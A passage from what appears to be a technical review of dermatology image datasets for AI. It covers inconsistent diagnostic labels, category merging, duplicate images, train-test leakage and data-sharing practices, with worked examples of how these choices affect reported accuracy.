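| Actinic keratosis | Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | Actinic keratosis | Actinic keratosis | Actinic keratosis |
| Bowen's disease | Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | SCC | SCC | No separate category |
| Invasive SCC | Not included | SCC | SCC | SCC |
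| Seborrhoeic keratosis | Benign keratosis | Benign keratosis | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Seborrhoeic keratosis |
| Solar lentigo | Benign keratosis | Benign keratosis | Not included | No separate category |

No two columns are the same. Fitzpatrick17k is the hardest to interpret because any images of Bowen's disease it contains could be labeled as SCC or as something else.

HAM10000 puts actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease in one category because Tschandl and colleagues regard both as non-invasive variants of SCC that doctors can treat locally without surgery. Its benign keratosis category combines seborrhoeic keratosis, solar lentigo and lichen planus-like keratosis (an inflamed form of either of the first two), because the three are biologically similar and pathologists often report them under one name. But Tschandl and colleagues warn that the three can look different through a dermatoscope,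 and that the inflamed form can resemble melanoma. The labels don't identify images of the inflamed form, so a model's score for benign keratosis doesn't show whether it can recognise that form.

### How ISIC split a HAM10000 category

The 2019 ISIC challenge reused HAM10000 alongside BCN20000, a collection from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. HAM10000 had combined actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease in one category. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, explain that the challenge included Bowen's disease under squamous cell carcinoma and kept actinic keratosis separate. In *Question re*, a thread on ISIC's forum, someone asked where to put Bowen's disease in another dataset so that its labels would match ISIC's. A reply on the organisers' behalf confirmed that they had subdivided HAM10000's combined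 category.

Published counts show how HAM10000's combined category was divided. *DACB-Net* (2024) lists 867 actinic keratoses and 628 SCCs in the 2019 training data. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) reports that Barcelona supplied 737 of the actinic keratoses and 431 of the SCCs. The remaining 130 actinic keratoses and 197 SCCs add up to 327, the size of HAM10000's combined category. Since HAM10000 has no invasive SCC, the 197 images labelled SCC, about 60% of the category, probably show Bowen's disease.

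Many researchers have overlooked the split. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) describes the 2019 data as HAM10000's seven categories plus SCC. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) does the same, and its table lists HAM10000's 327 images and the 867 from 2019 in one row, labelled AKIEC. It also wrongly gives the number of SCC images as 253, which is the number of vascular lesions. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* shortens the name of HAM10000's AKIEC category to "actinic keratoses", although most of the images in that category seem to show something else.

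Suppose a tester uses HAM10000 to check a perfect model that answers in the 2019 categories, and treats "actinic keratosis" as the equivalent of the combined category. The model labels the 197 images of Bowen's disease as SCC, and the tester marks them all wrong. The model is marked right on only 130 of the combined category's 327 images, or 39.8%. Overall accuracy is still 98.0% because the category is small, but balanced accuracy, the average of the scores for each category, falls to 91.4%. If the tester also accepts SCC as a correct answer for the combined category, every score returns to 100%.

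*BenchMD* (2023), a benchmark that combines several medical datasets, uses AKIEC in yet another way, to cover actinic keratosis, Bowen's disease and invasive SCC, which its clinicians considered part of one continuum. Its "other diseases" category includes benign keratoses from HAM10000 but not from BCN20000. By HAM10000's counts, benign keratoses would make up 81% of the category in that dataset. A model trained on one dataset would therefore encounter largely different diseases under the same label in the other.

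### Benign, malignant and precancerous

Researchers often reduce the categories to two, benign and malignant. They must then decide where to put actinic keratosis, which is neither harmless nor an invasive cancer.

The share of PAD-UFES-20 images that show cancer depends heavily on how actinic keratosis is classified. In *PAD-UFES-20*, Pacheco, Lima and colleagues (2020) count basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma as cancers, and actinic keratosis, moles and seborrhoeic keratosis as "skin disease". By that definition, 1,089 of the 2,298 images (47%) show cancer. Counting the 730 images of actinic keratosis as malignant would raise the share to 79%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes the dataset as having three benign and three malignant diagnoses, which classifies actinic keratosis as benign although it is a precancer.

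Suppose a model flags 90% of the cancers, 60% of the actinic keratoses and 10% of the moles and seborrhoeic keratoses in this dataset. Every row of the next table uses these same outputs.

| Treatment of actinic keratosis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 60% |
| Malignant | 78% | 90% |
| Left out of the test | 90% | 90% |

A paper that reported only the last row could describe the model as excellent, although it flags more than half of a very common type of lesion. The most useful row depends on the tool's purpose. Flagging an actinic keratosis is a false alarm if the tool decides who needs surgery for cancer, but it may be correct if the tool decides who should see a dermatologist. A paper should name the diseases in each category, because readers can't tell from "malignant" alone which row they are looking at.

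This choice now affects more images. *PRISM* introduces PAD-UFES-20+, an expanded version of PAD-UFES-20 with 16,318 samples collected from 6,063 patients between 2019 and 2025, and compares sample counts per category in the two versions.

### Matching, merging and dropping categories

To combine datasets or test a model on a new one, researchers must convert the labels to a common scheme. They match names that mean the same thing, merge narrow categories into broader ones, and drop categories that have no counterpart. Each step can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

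#### Matching synonyms

Fitzpatrick17k has separate labels for "pyogenic granuloma" and "granuloma pyogenic", which are the same disease. A model that always recognizes the disease but chooses between the two names at random would score about 50% on these images. Merging the labels would raise its score to 100%. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 Fitzpatrick17k categories in its tests instead of 114. Merging this pair would account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

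The same name can also cover different conditions in different datasets. *BCN20000*, a 2019 preprint by Combalia, Codella and colleagues describing the Barcelona collection, lists seborrhoeic keratosis as one of the collection's categories. The 2024 paper by Hernández-Pérez and colleagues labels an example of the same category "solar lentigo/seborrheic keratosis", and *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* treats solar lentigo and seborrhoeic keratosis as separate categories. Someone who relied on the preprint could match this category to PAD-UFES-20's seborrhoeic keratosis and unknowingly add solar lentigines (sun spots) to the test.

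Even when a disease category is correctly matched between datasets, the images in it can differ. The actinic keratoses in HAM10000 are all pigmented and all have pathology results. In PAD-UFES-20, the category also includes non-pigmented lesions, and only 24.4% of the images in it have a biopsy result. If a model does worse on one dataset's actinic keratoses than on the other's, the labels are probably not the reason.

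#### Merging into broader categories

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) added images from the 2020 ISIC challenge to those from 2019. The newer images had separate labels for lichenoid keratosis, solar lentigo and seborrhoeic keratosis, so the researchers relabelled all three as benign keratosis to fit the 2019 scheme.

Merging disease categories usually raises accuracy, because confusing the merged diseases no longer counts as a mistake. Suppose a model classifies 100 images of seborrhoeic keratosis and 100 of solar lentigo. In each group, it labels 70 correctly, 25 as the other disease and five as melanoma. Its accuracy is 70% if the two diseases are separate categories and 95% if they are merged.

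In the 2019 ISIC challenge, the 25 best algorithms correctly labelled an average of about 48% of squamous cell carcinoma images and labelled another 8% as actinic keratosis. If the organisers had kept a combined category for the two diseases, the same answers would have been correct for about 56% of these images.

The number of categories also affects how hard a test is. One model trained by Yan and colleagues scored 63% on HAM10000's seven categories and 32% on Fitzpatrick17k's 113, without training on labelled images from either dataset. Random guessing would score about 14% and 1% respectively. The Fitzpatrick17k result is arguably more impressive, although the datasets also differ in image type and quality.

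#### Dropping unmatched categories

Dataset creators often drop rare diseases before release. Pacheco and colleagues collected images of more than 50 types of skin lesion and kept the seven most common, which they reduced to six by merging Bowen's disease into squamous cell carcinoma (SCC). Limiting the categories this way leaves enough images in each to train a model, but patients will still come in with the excluded diseases.

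The test set for the 2019 challenge included diseases that were absent from the training data, which algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category. The median balanced accuracy on the Barcelona images was 42% with these diseases included and 49% without them. Expert dermatologists recognized 26% of the images of these diseases as belonging to none of the eight training categories, compared with 6% for the algorithms.

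The 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of the "none of the others" images as malignant. Combalia and colleagues conclude that using such systems in clinics would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. But some images in this category do show melanoma. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues list 2,040 "none of the others" images in the Barcelona test set, of which 632 (31%) show "nonprimary" melanoma, presumably melanoma that has spread or returned. The rest include benign growths, scars, inflammation and infections. Classifying a recurrent melanoma as malignant is a useful warning, even if the category is wrong.

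If the challenge images had the same mix and the algorithms flagged every nonprimary melanoma, they would have falsely flagged about 23% of the remaining images. If they flagged nonprimary melanomas and the remaining images equally often, they would have falsely flagged 47% of the latter. The conclusion about unnecessary biopsies probably still holds, but the size of the effect depends on what the organisers put in the leftover category.

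### Shared vocabularies

Some of these problems would disappear if every dataset used the same list of diseases. Several lists exist, but none was designed for training image classifiers across all skin diseases.

#### ICD-10 and ICD-11

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), published by the World Health Organization, gives each disease a code for health statistics and, in many countries, billing. The tenth edition, ICD-10, puts actinic keratosis among skin diseases (L57.0), Bowen's disease among cancers in situ (D04) and invasive SCC among malignant tumours (C44). This separates the diseases that HAM10000 combined. But C44 also covers basal cell carcinoma, which HAM10000, ISIC 2019 and PAD-UFES-20 all label separately, so converting their labels to C44 would lose information.

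ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, gives squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma separate codes and covers skin disease in much more detail than ICD-10. It lets users combine codes, for example to add a body site. Existing datasets gain little from this, since recoding can't recover a distinction that the original label left out.

To build SkinMap, Gröger and colleagues manually reconciled the diagnosis names in 29 datasets and then manually assigned ICD-10 codes "whenever possible". They used the codes only to analyse which diseases the archive covers, and trained their models on the original labels.

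Their table of rarely covered codes shows how difficult this is. It includes 1,308 images under "unspecified viral infection" with skin lesions and 436 under "unspecified sexually transmitted disease". Vague codes like these may be the best available if the source label named only a group of diseases. Other entries look like mistakes. The table assigns 34 images to secondary carcinoid tumours of the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, and four to tumour lysis syndrome, a metabolic complication of cancer treatment. A few wrong codes hardly affect an archive of 1.1 million images, but they matter more when researchers count the diseases it covers, because each one can add a disease that isn't there.

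#### SNOMED CT and the ISIC terms

SNOMED CT is a much larger vocabulary designed for electronic health records. Each concept has its own number, a set of synonyms and links to broader concepts, so software can recognize two names for one disease and find the broader group it belongs to. Pacheco and colleagues published a file that links the medical terms in their paper to SNOMED CT concepts. Their mixed SCC category still needs a broad code because the code for invasive SCC would be wrong for the images of Bowen's disease.

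*The SLICE-3D dataset*, which describes about 400,000 lesion images cut from total body photographs, uses ISIC's own list of terms for skin growths. Dermatology experts developed the list through a Delphi process, in which a panel votes over several rounds until it largely agrees. The list is a hierarchy, so a label can be as specific as the evidence allows. Lesions with a pathology report have precise terms, while most of the others are labelled "Benign", a branch in the top layer. This avoids guessing between a mole and a seborrhoeic keratosis, but the broad label is of little use for telling benign lesions apart. The list also covers only growths, so it doesn't help with eczema or ringworm.

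#### The disease hierarchy in Derm1M

Derm1M applies a hierarchy to skin disease in general. Yan and colleagues assembled 1,029,761 pairs of images and text from videos, articles, forums and other sources, and standardized the disease names to a list of 390 conditions. The hierarchy has four levels. Folliculitis, for example, is listed under bacterial diseases, then infectious diseases, then inflammatory diseases. A tester can therefore score a model at any level, and give it credit for recognizing a bacterial infection even if it names the wrong one.

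Four experts arranged 128 conditions in the hierarchy by hand. A large language model then placed the others over five rounds, with manual checks between rounds. The finished hierarchy has 371 conditions, about two thirds of them placed by the language model. Yan and colleagues left out another 19 conditions whose classification was uncertain.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The paper says the language model received a list of 407 diseases, not 390, and gives 371 as 91.1% of all diseases in Derm1M. That percentage fits a list of 407, whereas 371 of 390 would be 95.1%. If 407 is right, 36 conditions have no place in the hierarchy. Users who map their own labels to Derm1M need to know which list is final.

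### Which diseases the datasets cover

A shared vocabulary doesn't help with diseases that the images don't show. *Evaluation of diagnosis diversity in artificial intelligence datasets* (Chen, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) examines the range of diagnoses in a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a topic. Other audits indicate how uneven that range is.

The public skin cancer datasets that Wen and colleagues examined contained 6,861 images of basal cell carcinoma and 6,802 of melanoma, but only 873 of squamous cell carcinoma (SCC). The SCC count depends on whether Bowen's disease is classed as SCC. Wen and colleagues list eight categories for HAM10000 instead of seven, probably because they used the archive's labels after the split. If so, their SCC count would include Bowen's disease.

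Gröger and colleagues found that benign growths and skin cancers dominate the 29 datasets in SkinMap, and that some diagnoses appear in only one year's releases. All 325 images coded as contact dermatitis from plants date from 2020, and all 41 coded as androgenetic alopecia, the usual form of hair loss in men, date from 2016. Similar images may have a broader code that makes them harder to find, so these counts may be too low.

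### Can one scheme serve every purpose?

Different tools need different categories, which is a common objection to a standard list. A triage tool needs categories based on urgency, a cancer detector needs to separate malignant from benign lesions, and a tool for rashes needs separate labels for dozens of inflammatory and infectious diseases that a cancer detector could group together. The choice of categories also depends on the type of image. *A protocol for annotation of total body photography for machine learning* combines actinic keratosis with Bowen's disease but keeps solar lentigo, seborrhoeic keratosis and SCC separate, using categories chosen to suit the lower resolution of these photographs.

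Dataset creators can record detailed labels and leave any merging to users, who can't recover the original categories from merged labels alone. For example, according to *Skin Cancer Detection Using Deep Learning*, the Edinburgh Dermofit library has separate categories for actinic keratosis (45 images), intraepithelial carcinoma, also called Bowen's disease (78), and SCC (88). A user can combine the first two to match HAM10000's category (123 images), the last two to match ISIC's 2019 SCC category (166), or all three to match BenchMD's (211). ISIC did split HAM10000's category, presumably because its collaborators still had the original diagnoses.

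However, detailed labels leave fewer images in each category and can imply more certainty than doctors have. *Variability in the Histopathological Diagnosis of Non-Melanocytic Lesions Excised to Exclude Melanoma* suggests that one umbrella term for benign keratoses may be accurate, because solar lentigo, seborrhoeic keratosis and lichen planus-like keratosis lie on a spectrum. It also warns that oversimplified categories could prevent AI from revealing something new about these diseases. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* discusses a proposal to sort lesions into those that all pathologists on a panel call benign, those that all call malignant, and those on which they disagree.

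Dataset creators can apply these ideas and still use detailed labels if they keep each pathologist's diagnosis and use a hierarchy that allows a general answer. A lesion could then have the label "benign keratosis, type uncertain", and users could still group the lesions on which pathologists disagreed.

Merging disease labels can't produce every category a tool might need. Urgency depends on severity as well as diagnosis. A mild drug rash may need only a change of medicine, while a severe one can be life-threatening. Grouping disease names can't separate these two cases, so a dataset for triage needs a separate field for severity or urgency.

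## Why published results are hard to repeat

Other researchers can repeat a study of a skin disease model by rerunning the original code on the original images, rebuilding the study from its written description, or testing whether the finding holds for new patients. They need different materials for each approach.

| Type of repetition | What outsiders need | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
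| Rerun | The image files, labels, split and code, plus the software versions and the random seed (a number that fixes the random steps in training) | The published numbers follow from the data and code |
| Rebuild | A description of how the authors chose images, grouped diagnoses, split the data, prepared the images and trained the model | The result doesn't depend on details the authors left out |
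| New patients | The trained model or a way to query it, images of patients who are not in the training data, and labels in matching categories | The finding holds beyond the original patients |

Getting the same result by rerunning a study's code on the same data is weak evidence that the result is correct, because the rerun repeats any mistakes in the original. If a careless split put copies of test images in the training set, the rerun will give the same inflated accuracy. A failure on new patients is harder to interpret, because the original result may have been wrong or the new clinic may have different cameras, diagnoses or patients.

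Experiments on DermaMNIST, a miniature version of HAM10000, are easy to rerun but hard to check. Its creators shrank the images to 28 by 28 pixels so that researchers could test methods quickly, and released them as arrays of numbers without the original filenames. When Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh examined the dataset for *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024), they had to ask the creators for the filenames to see which lesions were in which set. They also read the code and found that the benchmark's 224-by-224-pixel images were enlargements of the 28-by-28 versions. Anyone who repeated the study using only the stated image size would probably shrink the 600-by-450 originals directly and train the model on much sharper images.

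### Access to images, models and independent tests

Daneshjou and colleagues reviewed 70 studies and measured how often outsiders could get the images and models. Of the 1,065,291 images, 257,372 (24.2%) were public or available on request. In 21 studies (30.0%), the authors stated that others could obtain the model publicly, on request or as a commercial product. Of the 57 studies that introduced a new algorithm, 14 (24.6%) tested it on images from a different source than the training data.

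The figure for models probably overstates availability. A commercial product may let outsiders test it on new patients, but it doesn't give them the training images. Authors who promise materials on request may also not reply. Wen and colleagues asked one team for its images and got no response. The audit didn't record whether authors shared their code, so it can't show how many studies could be rerun.

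The 24.2% public share of images may understate how much researchers rely on public data. The average numbers of images per study imply a total of about 1.33 million, more than the published total, which suggests that Daneshjou and colleagues counted each shared dataset only once. If images are counted once for every study that used them, and each private image appeared in just one study, the public share rises to about 39%. Most private datasets were used in only one study, and nobody outside the original team can rerun that study.

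Public sources can disappear, as the DermQuest atlas did. Wen and colleagues could not find XiangyaDerm, a Chinese dataset described as publicly released, at the address its creators had given.

A DOI is a permanent identifier that publishers can redirect when a dataset's web address changes, which makes the dataset less likely to be lost. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined how creators distribute 30 of the most cited machine learning datasets, ten of them medical. HAM10000 had a DOI. Fewer than half of the ten medical datasets came with a licence. Without one, users can't easily tell whether they may publish the exact subset they worked with.

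### How duplicates arise

Doctors often photograph one lesion several times. Abhishek and colleagues counted 7,470 lesions in the 10,015 images of HAM10000, and 1,956 of those lesions appear at least twice. This means 4,501 images, or 45%, show a lesion that also appears in another image.

ISIC builds its challenges from the same growing archive, so images recur from year to year. For the challenges in which teams outlined lesions, Abhishek and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Abhishek that 706 images were in the training sets for all three years from 2016 to 2018. The 2016 set had 900 images, so 78% of it reappeared in both later years. For the diagnosis challenges, Wen and colleagues found that all 1,512 test images from 2018 were also in the 2019 challenge.

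Dataset names can hide overlap between training and test images. For SkinMap, Gröger and colleagues list HAM10000 with 11,526 images, 1,511 more than the original release. The 2018 challenge test set also has 1,511 images, excluding one "easter egg" picture, so their version probably includes that test set. If so, a team that trained on that version and tested on the 2018 challenge would be testing on its own training images.

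Atlases are another source of duplicate images. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) traces many duplicates in loosely curated datasets to web pages that share an illustration or thumbnail, because software that downloads every page collects each copy. Fitzpatrick17k combines 12,672 images from the atlas DermaAmin with 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico, and Abhishek and colleagues found groups of up to ten copies in the combined dataset. Some copies differ in crop, brightness or resolution, and some are mirror images. Newer datasets that reuse these images can include the same duplicates. The SkinMap team describes SkinCAP, a set of 4,000 captioned images, as effectively a subset of Fitzpatrick17k.

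Users upload their own versions of dermatology datasets to Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can share a dataset. In May 2024, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found 640 ISIC-related datasets on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face. Those on Kaggle took up 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much as the 38 gigabytes on ISIC's own site. Some are useful adaptations, with cropped images or added lesion outlines. But several popular versions, with about 13,000 downloads, lacked a source or licence. Kaggle also had ten versions of PAD-UFES-20, one of which contained ISIC images. If a paper names its data only as "ISIC images from Kaggle", readers can't tell which of these hundreds of datasets the authors used.

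### Why a clean split needs identifiers

Researchers need a patient code for each image to keep all of a patient's images in one set. A random code is enough, because it only has to link images of the same person, not identify that person.

Without patient codes, researchers can't be sure that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of three moles on one man's back. Software can match two photographs of the same mole, but the three moles look different, so it can't reliably link them to one man. If two of the moles end up in the training set and the third in the test set, the model may recognise his skin instead of the disease. Lesion codes like those in HAM10000 let researchers keep all photographs of one mole in the same set, but not all photographs of one patient.

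Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined ten medical datasets and found clear patient-level information, such as a patient code for each case, in six of them. People who re-upload a dataset often keep only the images and diagnoses, so a copy may lack the patient codes in the original. Users may have to download the entire copy to check whether it includes them.

The codes that identify the lesion in each image can also be wrong. Abhishek and colleagues used fastdup, a program that measures how similar images are, to find the 1,000 most similar pairs in HAM10000, then inspected them. In 18 pairs, both images showed the same lesion but had different codes. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so there are probably few others.

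### What near-copies do to a test score

Suppose 15% of test images have near-copies in the training set. A model correctly classifies 98% of those images and 80% of the rest.

reported accuracy = 0.15 × 98% + 0.85 × 80% = 82.7%

The model's accuracy on unfamiliar images is 80%, so the reported figure is 2.7 percentage points too high. This excess equals the share of test images with near-copies multiplied by the gap in accuracy between those images and the rest. With the same gap, the excess would be 7.2 points if 40% of the test images had near-copies.

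Even a small excess can change which model seems best. A second model that scores 88% on the images with near-copies and 81% on the rest would have a reported accuracy of 82.1%. It would rank below the first model despite being more accurate on unfamiliar images.

Leakage may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, because the copied images may be easier than the others. If the first model would have scored 85% on them without training on the copies, its accuracy on the full test set would have been 80.8%. Leakage would then have added about two percentage points.

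Near-copies can also lower a score if their labels conflict. Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs of images in Fitzpatrick17k with a similarity above 0.95, and a reviewer confirmed that 1,402 of them were duplicates. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs (6.5%), the two images had different diagnoses, so a model that had memorised one image in training would be marked wrong if the other were in the test set.

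The skin type labels conflicted much more often, in 803 pairs (56%). In 199 pairs (14%), they were more than one type apart. These pairs are almost all copies of the same picture, so differences between patients can't explain the conflicts.

### Scores before and after cleaning

It seems natural to measure leakage by removing the duplicates and testing again, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to interpret.

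DermaMNIST's creators didn't keep images of the same lesion together when they split the data, so 641 lesions were in both the training and test sets. Abhishek and colleagues fixed this by moving images into the training set, which reduced the test set from 2,005 images to 1,227. They also made an extended version that uses all of HAM10000 for training and the separate 2018 challenge images for testing. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 28-by-28-pixel images.

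| Version | Training images | Test images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% | 0.917 |
| Corrected | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% | 0.946 |
| Extended | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% | 0.892 |

Accuracy rose by nine points after the correction, although removing leakage should lower it. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores, because the corrected version has more training images and a different test set. The images they moved mostly showed lesions that had been photographed several times, which may have been harder to classify. The lower score on the extended version doesn't measure leakage either, since its test images came from a separate collection.

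Groh and colleagues divided Fitzpatrick17k into a training set and a validation set, with no separate test set. They used the validation images both to choose the best version of the model and to report its accuracy. This favours versions that happen to do well on those images, so the reported accuracy tends to be too high.

Abhishek and colleagues removed duplicates and off-topic pictures, including some of plants and animals, and created separate training, validation and test sets. They then repeated the seven tests from the original paper.

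| Test images | Original accuracy | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by a dermatologist | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Random sample | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| All from Atlas Dermatologico | 27.4% | 16.6% |
| All from DermaAmin | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Skin types III to VI | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Skin types I, II, V and VI | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| Skin types I to IV | 7.7% | 12.1% |

Accuracy fell in three tests and rose in four. Abhishek and colleagues argue that duplicates had inflated the original results, which could explain the falls but not the rises. They caution that the scores aren't directly comparable because the training and test images changed. They also searched for the best training settings in each test, which may have raised some scores.

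Duplicates are an especially poor explanation for the fall to 4.7% accuracy on the verified images, where the model correctly classified ten of 215. Accuracy was 24.1% on the random sample, which came from the same cleaned dataset.

The cleaning may also have removed usable images. Abhishek and colleagues cut the dataset by 31%, from 16,577 images to 11,394. They kept one image from each group of duplicates if the labels agreed and otherwise removed the whole group. They report 2,297 groups, too many to come from the 1,425 closest pairs, so they must have relied largely on a looser similarity threshold of 0.90. Among pairs with similarity between 0.90 and 0.95, 46% have different diagnoses, about seven times the rate among the closest pairs. Many of these pairs may therefore show different patients whose skin looks similar.

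Researchers could measure leakage more directly by reporting a model's accuracy separately for test images with and without near-copies in the training set. They could also retrain the model without the near-copies and test it on the same images.

### How software searches for copies and wrong labels

Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (*Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, 2022) searched for duplicates in the ISIC challenges from 2016 to 2020. According to Abhishek and colleagues, the team first removed images with repeated filenames. It then spent 72 hours comparing a random selection of training images using several measures of similarity, and finally compared checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

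Cassidy and colleagues found overlap between the challenges and used the results to build cleaner training, validation and test sets. Some duplicates may remain, because the similarity search covered only a selection of images. Comparing checksums finds only exact copies, since resizing or cropping an image changes its checksum. Every image in Fitzpatrick17k has a different checksum, although the dataset contains many visible copies.

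SelfClean, the program that Gröger and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares what images look like instead. It trains a network on the dataset's own images without using their diagnoses. In the version that worked best, the network learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image. It then converts each image into an embedding. The distance between images i and j, with embeddings e_i and e_j, is:

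distance = (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)) / 2

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1. SelfClean ranks all pairs from closest to farthest, with the likely duplicates at the top.

To find wrong diagnoses, it calculates each image's distance s to the nearest image with the same label and distance d to the nearest image with a different label.

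label score = d² / (s² + d²)

A low score means the label may be wrong. If s is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the score is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.1, which is low because the image looks more like another disease than the one on its label. SelfClean also lists off-topic images, which stand apart when it groups similar images. A person can review the top of each list, or the program can apply a statistical cut-off.

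With the automatic cut-off, SelfClean estimated a near-duplicate rate of 14.8% in Fitzpatrick17k. In the 2019 ISIC data, it found a rate of 5.4%, not counting the near-duplicates that the metadata accounted for. Each problem it looks for had a rate below 1% in DDI, PAD-UFES-20 and HAM10000. Splitting HAM10000 at random is still unsafe, because 45% of its images show the same lesion as another image.

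SelfClean is more reliable at finding duplicates than at finding wrong labels. The team added artificial faults to DDI and measured average precision, which is high when the faults are near the top of SelfClean's list. It was about 50% for duplicates but only 14% to 21% for wrong labels, where a random order would score about 5%. Skin diseases often look alike, so a correctly labelled image can look most like images of another disease. SelfClean's estimate for wrong labels in Fitzpatrick17k was less than 1%, but dermatologists judged 3.4% of a sample to be mislabelled.

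The SelfClean team also measured how cleaning changes scores, using 100 random splits of each dataset. Removing the flagged images from Fitzpatrick17k's test data lowered the macro-F1 score by 4.1 points for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but only 0.6 points for a linear one. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the diagnosis of the most similar training images, so a near-copy in the training data often provides the correct label. This is better evidence about leakage than the benchmark comparisons above, because the classifier and its training data stayed the same. The change also reflects the removal of wrongly labelled and off-topic images, but SelfClean flagged few of those.

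The team advises against deleting everything that SelfClean flags, since an unusual image may show a rare disease and a near-duplicate may be a deliberate follow-up photograph. For test data, they recommend having a person confirm each problem, leaving the labels unchanged, and reporting how many problems were found. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* describes a similar procedure for six dermatology datasets. Several dermatologists confirmed the problems before the team removed irrelevant images and near-duplicates.

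### When an external test set is not external

An external test is more convincing than a test on held-out images from the same clinic, but only if the two datasets are really separate. The SkinMap team compared all 29 of its datasets using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the average and the spread of their embeddings differ. If each image had only one number, the formula would be:

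distance = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

SkinMap applies the same idea to all 1,024 numbers in its embeddings. The closest pairs of datasets included Fitzpatrick17k with SkinCAP, the 2017 ISIC challenge with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center archive, and Derm1M with a collection of PubMed images. The ISIC challenges from 2016 to 2020 also formed a cluster. Gröger and colleagues conclude that many published external tests may in effect be internal.

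That conclusion is plausible, but the distances can't confirm it. If researchers randomly split a large group of patients into two datasets, the distance between the datasets would be close to zero even though they shared no patients. Two very different datasets could also share a few hundred images and still be far apart. To find shared images, researchers must compare the images themselves. The SkinMap team also didn't count how many published studies had trained on one dataset and tested on a closely related one.

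A small distance between two datasets is still a useful warning because, even if they share no patients, a test on very similar images is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a different kind of clinic. SkinMap identifies PH2 and MED-NODE as the most distinctive datasets and recommends such outliers for demanding tests. Both are tiny, however, so the estimated spread across 1,024 numbers is unreliable and tends to inflate the distance.

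SkinMap's archive probably still contains duplicates, and therefore fewer distinct images than the reported 1,135,082. The team removed duplicates by comparing identifiers, which left 16,574 of Fitzpatrick17k's 16,577 images, although that dataset contains many visually identical images with different filenames. The team also kept SkinCAP as a separate dataset. The list of datasets gives 5,619 images for both SD-128 and CAN5600, which could be a copying error or mean that the two collections are the same.

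### Privacy and sharing

Full access to the images would make all these checks easier, but it could expose patients. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) notes that even anonymised data can identify a patient. Patient codes let researchers split the data so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets, but they add to this risk because linked photographs reveal more about a person than unlinked ones.

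Patient privacy is a strong argument against publishing every image with all its metadata, but a much weaker one for withholding code or a description of how the authors split the data. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) describes the barriers to releasing medical data as "typically not insurmountable" and notes that organisations such as The Cancer Imaging Archive help researchers release it. Daneshjou and colleagues cite ISIC as proof that sharing can work in dermatology. But most of ISIC's images are close-ups of single lesions, which are easier to anonymise than photographs of a rash on someone's face.

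Controlled access is a compromise. To use the chest X-rays in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), researchers must agree not to share the data or try to identify anyone, and must release their code with any publication. To use the original images and written reports, they must also complete a training course. Dermatology collections could adopt similar terms, but they depend on users complying. A 2024 study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found a version of MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face with no documentation or reference to its source.

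#### Access to the model

Daneshjou and colleagues recommend that authors who can't release their images or model at least let researchers query the model through an application programming interface (API). Researchers can then send images and receive the model's answers while the model stays private.

An API lets outsiders test a model on new patients, but not rerun its training. They also can't check whether their test images were in the training data unless the developer helps. The developer needs to keep each version available, since an unannounced update could change the results. Sending patients' photographs to a company raises privacy concerns, so some hospitals will need a copy of the model they can run themselves.

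#### Fixed image lists

Authors who use public images can publish the identifier of every image and the set it belongs to. The ISIC Archive's *ISIC Balanced* collection partly does this by preserving the 9,810 images that Cassidy and colleagues used. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Dermoscopic Images and Clinical Metadata* (2025) later used the same images, which makes the two studies easier to compare.

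The collection lists only 6,558 specified lesions and 1,513 specified patients, so some images must share a lesion or have no lesion code. Anyone who makes a new split still has to check for leakage. Abhishek and colleagues went further by publishing fixed training, validation and test sets for their cleaned version of Fitzpatrick17k.

A recent dataset from outside dermatology is a good model for such lists. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) describes 86,893 images from 56,013 medical articles. Each image's identifier combines the article, case and figure numbers, so users can trace the image to its source. The creators also published a file that assigns every image to a set and keeps each article's images together. Each article describes a single case, so this also keeps a patient's images together unless two articles describe the same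 person.

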